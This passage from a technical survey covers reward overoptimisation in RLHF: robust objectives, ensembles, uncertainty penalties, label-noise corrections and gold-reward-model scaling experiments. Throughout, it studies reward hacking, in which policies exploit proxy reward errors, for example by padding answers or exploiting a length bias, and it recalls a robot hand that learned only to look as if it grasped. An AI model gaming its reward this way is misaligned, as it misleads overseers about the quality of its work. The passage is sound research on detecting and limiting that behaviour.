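Sriraman and Block object to squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n returns. They add that annotators supply only comparisons, so a numerical true reward may not exist. They also read the experiments of Huang, Block and colleagues as showing that well-tuned best-of-n mostly was more accurate than pessimism or needed fewer samples. They accept that best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward. They also prove that the chi-squared policy's shortfall in win rate can exceed that of their own rule by any factor, though both shortfalls may be small even when the ratio between them is large.

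The objection about scale is sound because Bradley-Terry data barely determine the size of large reward gaps, so a method that uses only the order of the proxy scores loses only unreliable information. But pairwise error counts every misordered pair equally, however small the difference in quality. If most answers differ in quality by 0.01 and the errors are around 0.02, the reward model misorders a large share of pairs, but this does no harm because the answers are almost equally good.

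Whether to ignore the size of gold rewards as well is a separate question. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. Those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, whether their gold reward is $-5$ or $-5{,}000$. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that when rewards are unbounded, a small pairwise error places no limit on the loss of average reward. Their construction relies on a small set of answers that matter a great deal, and a win rate doesn't reflect how much they matter.

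For questions with right and wrong answers, the two goals coincide, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. The papers disagree about open-ended answers, where quality comes in degrees. The win-rate results also weaken when the opponent isn't the reference policy. If the opponent gives some answers $L$ times as often as the reference policy does, the error term grows by a factor of $L$. Public benchmarks often use a much stronger model as the opponent, which could make $L$ enormous.

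### Sigmoid rewards

The sigmoid reward $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ gives a similar result without changing the penalty. Because it lies between 0 and 1, a KL-penalised policy's density ratio can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever the raw score. The error in the transformed reward lies between $-1$ and 1, so it is light-tailed (it has exponential moments) even if the raw errors are heavy-tailed. A KL penalty works under this condition, and the KL bound limits the change in average error to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

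The limit on the density ratio applies to extreme scores. Moderate errors get through almost untouched, as one can see from the value of one more point at different distances above the reference answer, again with $\beta=0.231$:

| Lead over the reference answer | Factor for one more point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.02 |

With the sigmoid, an ordinary answer overrated by one point gains as much as it would under a plain KL penalty with $\beta=1$. If padding raises an answer's score by two points, the policy still multiplies that answer's odds by 5.2. The sigmoid therefore limits the effect of rare large errors but does little about common small ones.

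Passing scores through a sigmoid can be a disadvantage when the noise is independent and light-tailed. Such noise cancels out of the KL solution with raw scores, but not after the sigmoid. If the scores carry normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, an answer that is truly one point better than the reference answer gets an average reward of about 0.65 instead of 0.73, and one that is three points worse gets about 0.13 instead of 0.05. The noise narrows the gap in average reward between good and bad answers, so the policy learns less from the same scores.

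Error in the reference answer's score also starts to matter. It cancels when one simply subtracts a baseline, but inside the sigmoid it shifts every answer along the curve. If the reward model underrates the reference answer by 3, answers that should have leads of 0 and 1 appear to have leads of 3 and 4, and the better one gains a factor of 1.14 rather than 2.72. Their order stays the same, but most of the incentive to prefer the better answer is gone. Averaging over several reference answers makes such a large error less likely.

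### What the protection costs

Now suppose the reward model's score was correct and the outlier's gold reward really is 10. The average gold reward would be 9.6 under the KL-penalised policy, 0.18 under the chi-squared policy, 0.09 under the sigmoid policy and 0.03 under the capped policy. All these methods depend only on the score and the reference probability, which are the same in both cases, so they can't treat a false 10 differently from a true one.

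The coverage terms also express this. A target policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 0.001 has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, and the guarantees for it are correspondingly weak. A developer who expects excellent answers to be that rare has to loosen the constraint, and then depends on the reward model to score those answers correctly.

Chi-squared methods keep average reward as the goal and respond to larger scores in proportion. Sigmoid and win-rate objectives change the goal, so they can prefer an option with a lower average reward. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which one option always has a reward of 0, and the other has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and $-20$ otherwise, for a mean of $-1.1$. An objective based on wins prefers the second option because it wins 90% of comparisons. A sigmoid reward with the first option as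 the reference also prefers the second, because its average is $0.9\times0.731=0.66$, above the 0.5 for a tie.

For a language model, the second option might be a habit of answering confidently that usually pleases and occasionally does serious harm. The problem arises when the policy can't separate the harmful answers from the others in advance. If it could, it could drop only the harmful ones.

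Common training methods may already make this trade without anyone choosing it. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In Yu's simulations of such a choice, the method settled on the lower-mean option in all 20 runs, and only the version without that division settled on the higher-mean option.

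## Objectives built for a wrong reward model or wrong labels

The penalties and caps in the previous section treat equally high scores alike, even when some are supported by much less preference data than others. The score for a common kind of answer is based on many comparisons, while the score for an unusual one is mostly extrapolated. Some robust objectives account for this difference by optimising against the worst reward that still fits the comparisons. Others assume that some of the comparisons are wrong.

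### The least favourable reward

Suppose the comparisons show that answer A is between 0.8 and 1.2 points better than a typical answer, and that answer C is between 1 point worse and 7 points better. The midpoints are 1 and 3, so ordinary optimisation picks C. A max-min objective scores each policy by the lowest reward compatible with the data, which is 0.8 for A and $-1$ for C, so it picks A. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 3, choosing A gives 2 points less reward.

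In general the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\,r(x,y_0)\Big\}$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards compatible with the data and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ supplies the typical answers. The baseline is necessary because Bradley-Terry comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. Without it, the worst reward could be lower by any constant, and every policy would look infinitely bad. Subtracting a baseline leaves the optimum unchanged when the reward is fixed, but here it affects which reward is the worst one.

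### From the worst case to a supervised loss

A search over all compatible rewards sounds impractical for a language model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, showed that one version reduces to DPO plus a familiar extra term. They start from

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\,r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

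where $\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward $r$ on the comparisons. Instead of a strict boundary between compatible and incompatible rewards, a reward that fits the data badly pays for it through this loss. The weight $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. The reduction takes four steps.

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that one looks for the best policy under each reward and then for the worst reward. This is valid if the reward functions form a suitably convex set, as linear ones do.
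2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, and its penalised reward is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is a search over rewards:

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

3. Write the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, as in DPO. The term $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ cancels, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log\big(\pi(y_0\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)\big)$.
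4. The same substitution turns the Bradley-Terry loss into the DPO loss. The probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)$ in the bracket is a constant, so one can drop it.

The result is

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's answers. Liu and colleagues used the annotators' chosen answers as the baseline in their experiments, so this term pulls the policy towards those answers, which may come from quite different models. The reference policy enters through the KL penalty and appears only in the DPO log-ratios.

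Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three answers whose gold rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. In the only comparison, the first answer beat the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that splits its probability evenly between the first and the third. That policy's average gold reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. When the supervised term is added to the loss, the policy that minimises it always gives the first answer.

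If the annotator in this example had clicked the wrong button, the supervised term would have moved all the probability to the second answer. The method handles missing comparisons well, but it does not protect against a wrong label on a pair that was compared only once.

Its guarantee, like the one for chi-squared preference optimisation, requires the comparisons to cover the target policy well. With $N$ Bradley-Terry comparisons, the shortfall against that policy then shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The bound contains roughly the same enormous factor, $e^{2R}$, and also grows with the target's KL from the reference policy.

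Liu and colleagues trained two families of models with about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 150 test prompts for each. The new method beat DPO 56% to 44% in the first family and 54% to 46% in the second. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither result is convincing alone. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the new method's win rate was 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% in the first family, and 15.5% against 15.4% in the second.

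They also found that the chosen answers kept a higher log-probability than under DPO, and they interpreted this as reduced overoptimisation. But the supervised loss directly raises this log-probability, so it would have gone up even if the answers had not improved. To measure overoptimisation itself, they would have needed to track a gold reward during training, which they didn't do.

### Ensembles

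One way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The usual version trains $K$ models that differ in their random seeds and subtracts a multiple of their variance from their average score:

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big(r_k(x,y)\big)$$

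Suppose three models score a bad answer 10, 0 and 0. The average is 3.3 and the variance 22.2, so even $\gamma=0.1$ reduces the score to 1.1. If all three score it 10, the variance is zero and the score stays at 10.

To see what this means for noise, write each model's score as $r_k=g+c+e_k$, where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $e_k$ is the model's own. Averaging divides the variance of the individual errors by $K$ and leaves $c$ as it was. The disagreement measures only the individual errors, so the penalty can't detect $c$ either. If each model's total error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the average has an error of standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/K}$:

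| Correlation between models | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar errors. This is unsurprising when the members are trained on the same comparisons, since a new random seed doesn't change which labels an annotator got wrong. The members therefore partly share even the errors caused by chance labelling mistakes, which fresh data would average out.

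### Uncertainty from the reward model's last layer

Ensembles are also expensive, since developers have to keep several reward models in memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single one. The estimate uses the last-layer embedding $h(x,y)$, the hidden state that the reward model multiplies by a weight vector $\phi$ to get the score:

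$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{h(x,y)^\top M^{-1}h(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}h(x_i,y_i)\,h(x_i,y_i)^\top$$

where the sum covers all the answers in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the confidence level. If $M$ is 10,000 in one direction of the embedding space and 4 in another, a unit step in the first direction has an uncertainty of $0.01b$ and one in the second $0.5b$. An answer that resembles nothing in the data therefore gets a large $U$.

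Their method, AdvPO, optimises against the worst weight vector in the confidence region. The minimum has a closed form. Let $d$ be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of a set of reference answers. AdvPO then maximises

$$\hat\phi^\top d-b\sqrt{d^\top M^{-1}d}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the fitted weight vector. The penalty depends on the average movement of the policy's answers, so it is milder than a penalty on each answer's own uncertainty. If half of the answers move one way in the embedding space and half move the opposite way, $d$ is zero and so is the penalty. This makes sense for errors in $\phi$, because a weight that overrates one half underrates the other by the same amount.

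It also determines which errors AdvPO can handle. The confidence region describes mistaken weights on features that the data cover thinly. It doesn't describe independent random errors on each answer, because $\phi$ can't explain them, and the theorem behind $U$, which assumes an infinitely wide network, puts whatever $\phi$ can't explain into an unspecified constant. If annotators consistently overrate length, $U$ is small where the reward model is wrong, because the data cover length very well.

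A subtler problem is that $M$ sums the embeddings of single answers, while Bradley-Terry comparisons are informative only about differences between two answers. If both answers to a prompt always share some feature, $M$ counts that feature as well covered even though no comparison tested it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on two datasets, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH) and TL;DR summaries. Disagreement among three smaller reward models did not rise steadily with the gap on TL;DR, even with two more models added. In the same set-up, PPO overoptimised on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed at a small KL with a high gold reward.

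They then trained on human preferences and compared answers using GPT-4 together with human labellers, because GPT-4 alone was sensitive to the order of the answers. AdvPO's wins and losses, in per cent, were as follows, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | HH: wins–losses | TL;DR: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalised per answer | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
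| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

On TL;DR, AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, but it led a version of PPO that used the same reference answers by only 16. Much of the advantage there seems to come from good reference answers rather than pessimism. On HH, where the reference answers vary in quality, removing them made much less difference.

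In the film-review experiment by Wu and colleagues, DPO reached a lower reward at a small KL when the reference policy had been fine-tuned on poor text, but the gap closed past about 10 nats. A poor reference policy therefore does the most harm when the trained policy stays close to it.

### Regret instead of reward

Standard max-min objectives can be too cautious, as the choice between A and C suggests. An alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward. The worst regret from choosing A is 6.2, which occurs if C is worth 7 and A is worth 0.8. The worst regret from choosing C is only 2.2, so C is better by this criterion. Choosing C 74% of the time and A otherwise reduces the worst regret further, to 1.6.

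Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. They allow any distribution over reward functions within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted reward, a distance that measures how far one would have to shift the scores. Because only the average reward matters to the policy, this reduces to something simple. For each prompt, the errors of all the answers may add up to at most $\delta$ in absolute size. With proxy rewards $\hat r_i$ and probabilities $\pi_i$, the two criteria become

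$$\text{reward: }\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\Big\},\qquad \text{regret: }\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)\Big\}$$

If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, and $\delta=2$, the reward criterion splits the probability equally between the top two. The regret criterion gives the top answer 75% and the next 25%, because its split takes the top answer's lead into account.

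Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the answers correctly, the regret criterion's policy has at least as high a gold reward as the reward criterion's. This is weak evidence for the regret criterion, because with a correct ranking the best policy would always give the top answer and not hedge. The same is true on average when the errors are independent and normal. Hedging is useful when the highest scores are suspect, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

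Neither formula contains a reference policy. As $\delta$ grows, the regret-optimal policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish. The practical algorithm avoids this because it works with answers sampled from the current policy. It adds a bonus to each score before a standard group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) update. In the underlying theory, the bonus is largest for high-scoring answers that the policy still gives too rarely. It therefore keeps probability spread across several high-scoring answers instead of lowering suspicious scores, and a rare overrated answer can get the bonus too.

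The algorithm uses the reference policy again to set $\delta$, which rises with the current policy's KL divergence from the reference. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality justifies this, because it allows a larger average error when the KL is larger.

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters against a small reward model that agreed with a larger, held-out one on 85.7% of pairs. The larger model served as the gold reward. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs:

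| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward there | KL there (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, basic version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Among the earlier remedies, both ensembles and the worst-case reward method peaked below plain PPO. So did two other published methods, BSPO (0.96), which discourages unfamiliar answers, and InfoRM (0.87), which changes how the reward model learns. The comparison did not include AdvPO or the supervised-loss method. Comparing peaks also ignores how slowly a method declines afterwards, which may matter more than the height of its peak if nobody can tell when to stop training.

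The basic version of the regret criterion did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, so the criterion alone doesn't explain the best score. The full version also spreads the bonus smoothly over the sampled answers and lets $\delta$ grow with KL. Wang and colleagues recommend using a stronger reward model to calibrate $\delta$ and tune the other settings, so the method needs some access to one.

### Does a KL penalty repair the reward?

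Wang and colleagues call KL control a last-resort hedge. They argue that it limits how far the policy can move, but the policy still optimises the same misspecified reward inside a smaller region. They would rather correct the reward itself. They also cite work arguing that a KL penalty can exclude good policies far from the reference.

A KL penalty adds no information about which answers are good. The same objection applies to the critics' own bonus, because the algorithm computes it from the proxy scores, the policy's probabilities and the KL.

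The line between restricting the policy and correcting the reward is also less clear than it looks. The Donsker-Varadhan formula gives an exact identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{e}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-e]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big]\Big\}$$

The left side is the usual penalised objective. The right side is a max-min objective in which $e$ is the reward model's error, and the last term penalises large errors on answers that are common under the reference policy. The least favourable error is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty therefore treats an answer as overrated by 0.69 points if it is 1,000 times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A chi-squared penalty can be interpreted similarly, with a different set of errors.

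The part of the objection that still holds is that this correction ignores the comparison data, so it is the same whether annotators compared thousands of similar answers or none. A method that estimates where the data are sparse could in principle be cautious only there. AdvPO and the method of Liu and colleagues try to do this, but both start from an objective that includes a KL penalty.

The experimental evidence against the KL penalty is weak. Wang and colleagues point to large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without one, but at least one of these runs used rule-based rewards, which don't have a learned model's errors. In their own comparison, they trained without a KL penalty in the loss, so the results can't show whether the regret method beats a well-tuned penalty.

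### Correcting for flipped labels

All the methods so far assume that the labels are honest draws from people's preferences. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead assume random label flips at a known rate $\epsilon$ below one half. Let $\ell(w,l)$ be the DPO loss for a pair recorded as "$w$ beat $l$". Their corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell(w,l)=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(w,l)-\epsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

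With $\epsilon=0.2$ this is $1.33\,\ell(w,l)-0.33\,\ell(l,w)$. If A is the true winner in 100 pairs and 20 of them are mislabelled, the 80 correctly labelled pairs contribute $106.7\,\ell(A,B)-26.7\,\ell(B,A)$ and the 20 mislabelled pairs contribute $26.7\,\ell(B,A)-6.7\,\ell(A,B)$. The total is $100\,\ell(A,B)$, which is the loss on clean labels.

Developers had already been using label smoothing, which adds the two losses instead of subtracting them, giving $(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(w,l)+\epsilon\,\ell(l,w)$. Another option is to maximise the likelihood of the noisy labels, using $(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(u)+\epsilon\,\sigma(-u)$ as the probability of the recorded outcome, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's in the DPO loss.

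Suppose A truly beats B 90% of the time, a reward gap of 2.20. With $\epsilon=0.2$ it wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons. The table shows the gap that each loss would fit with unlimited data, and how strongly one comparison pushes $u$ upwards when the policy disagrees with the label ($u=-3$), is neutral, or agrees with it ($u=3$):

| Loss | Fitted gap | Push at $u=-3$ | Push at $u=0$ | Push at $u=3$ |
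|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.30 | $-0.15$ |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 2.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Corrected loss | 2.20 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

With plenty of data, random label flips shrink the gaps DPO learns between answers but don't change the answers' order. This has a similar effect to a larger $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. Label smoothing shrinks the gaps further, while the corrected loss restores them.

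With only one comparison per pair, the corrected loss pushes hardest on labels that contradict the policy's preference, which are the ones most open to doubt. Under DPO the lead of an undefeated answer grows ever more slowly, but the corrected loss keeps pushing because it falls without limit as the lead grows. Label smoothing stops at a lead of 1.39. Under the noisy-label likelihood, a label that strongly contradicts the policy's preference has almost no effect, which seems the most sensible response to a probable misclick. Chowdhury and colleagues set this likelihood aside because its average doesn't equal the clean DPO loss, but it still finds the right gap when there are enough data.

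Their guarantee is for simpler policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, so that many pairs inform the same few parameters. The error is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of parameters}}{\text{number of comparisons}}}$$

Under this bound, matching the accuracy obtained with clean labels takes 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 0.2, and 25 times as many at 0.4. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues found that DPO tolerated noise in some settings, but its performance dropped sharply at high flip rates. At those rates, the corrected loss performed better than both DPO and label smoothing.

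These were artificial flips, equally likely for every pair. Real labelling mistakes are more common when the two answers are close in quality, and some consistently favour one kind of answer. If two in three annotators prefer a worse answer because it is longer, correcting for an assumed flip rate of $\epsilon=0.2$ raises the recorded 67% preference to 78%. This widens the gap in favour of the worse answer from 0.69 to 1.25 in log-odds. The correction also doesn't address pointwise noise from other causes.

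### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Reward distillation deals with the undefeated answer differently. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025), first fit an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ and then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences:

$$\left(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

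Like IPO, this objective gives each pair a finite target, but the target varies by pair. If the reward model scores two answers 0.3 apart, their log-ratios should differ by 3 at $\beta=0.1$, whichever answer the annotator chose. A wrong label then affects the policy only through its effect on the reward model, which has also learned from similar pairs.

The policy copies the reward model's errors just as faithfully, because distillation has the same ideal solution as the KL-penalised objective.

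For this reason Fisch and colleagues also distil from a family of reward models and optimise against the least favourable member. The reduction that gave Liu and colleagues their supervised loss applies here too, with the reference policy as the baseline. The solution is the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ among those that match some member of the family. This divergence reverses the usual order of arguments and mainly penalises moving probability away from the reference policy's common answers. Moving 90% of the probability to answers the reference policy never gives adds 2.3 nats, but moving 1% adds only 0.01.

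Fisch and colleagues reported better robustness when the preference data came from a shifted distribution. The protection depends on at least one reward model in the family being roughly right. A family trained on different subsets of the same length-biased comparisons may not include such a model.

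## Experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

In the theory so far, the value of a KL penalty depends on how a reward model's errors relate to quality. Measuring that relation requires a judge that can score huge numbers of answers consistently. People are too slow and expensive for this. A win rate from 100 human comparisons has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and experimenters need a new estimate at many stages of every training run. Most controlled experiments therefore use a second, larger reward model in place of human judges.

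### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues set the pattern that later experiments follow.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its scores as gold rewards.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers and the gold model picked the winner of each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.
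4. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both rewards.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled gold rewards to have a variance of 1. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers:

| $n$ | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
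|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | $-0.19$ | $-0.52$ |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | $-0.34$ |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between $n=10$ and $n=100$, the proxy reward rose by 0.66 while the gold reward fell by 0.82. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many questions.

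In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than "a sponge", which is the answer to the riddle. A gold model is also a reward model with errors of its own, which is a weakness of the design. If it shares an error with the proxy, such as a bias towards long answers, then a policy that exploits the error raises both rewards, and the experiment counts this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues cite the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

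The design also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model can show how far a learned proxy drifts from its labeller, but not whether the labeller was right. A fall in gold reward is therefore good evidence that the proxy has failed, but a rise is weaker evidence that people would be pleased.

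### Where the two curves peak

Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its slope, $a-2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d=a/2b$, where the gold reward is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gold reward returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

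For reinforcement learning the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. Gold reward is back at its starting level when $d=e^{a/b}$, at $e^2$ or about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. With made-up coefficients:

| | Best-of-n ($a=1$, $b=0.25$) | Reinforcement learning ($a=1$, $b=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 4 nats ($n\approx148$) | 20 nats |
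| Gold reward at the peak | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| KL at which all the gain is gone | 16 nats ($n\approx24$ million) | 148 nats |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Their reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, and they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

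Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in initial slope between the proxy and gold reward curves to noise (regressional Goodhart) and $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies have a smaller $b$, so gold reward peaks later and higher. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy, and $b$ fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the parameter count rose. The peak is sensitive to small changes in $b$. In the made-up example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it from 20 nats to 106.

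More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped much more than repeated passes over the same ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over them gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues say that other internal results at OpenAI contradict this.

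They also found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss reach similar gold rewards under best-of-1,000, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. This is more encouraging than the earlier argument that a proxy can be accurate on average but disastrously wrong about the responses it scores highest. But all these proxies had the same architecture and the same labeller, so their errors were probably similar. Test loss may be a poorer guide to gold reward when comparing reward models from different sources.

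Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. So the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy's errors, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

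The curves also give an estimate of how much a developer might gain by collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$, and each new reward model is as good near its own starting policy as the first was, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. At the peak in the made-up reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise gold reward from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large $k$, because the curve is wrong at short distances.

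### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

None of the reinforcement learning runs so far had a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues then tried several penalty strengths, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one but no higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards.

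The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward. Its only effect on gold reward was to make training settle at a lower KL, which a developer could also achieve by stopping an unpenalised run early. This is still a form of protection, because a penalised run that settles before the peak won't go past it however long training continues.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also complicates the result because it limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, so even the runs without an explicit penalty had a kind of moving anchor. This moving anchor appeared to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

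### Overoptimisation when the loss already contains the reference

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO-type methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit and the reference policy appears throughout their losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each of three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss falls to zero once $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 1.

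This experiment used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because it had no gold reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points and reflects GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. Win rates generally rose with KL and then fell. When $\beta$ was small, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. A Gemma 2 model trained on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO or SLiC showed the same pattern.

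IPO, which has a finite target for each pair, stayed at a lower KL and overoptimised less. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference policy than larger models at the same $\beta$, and deteriorated almost at once. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

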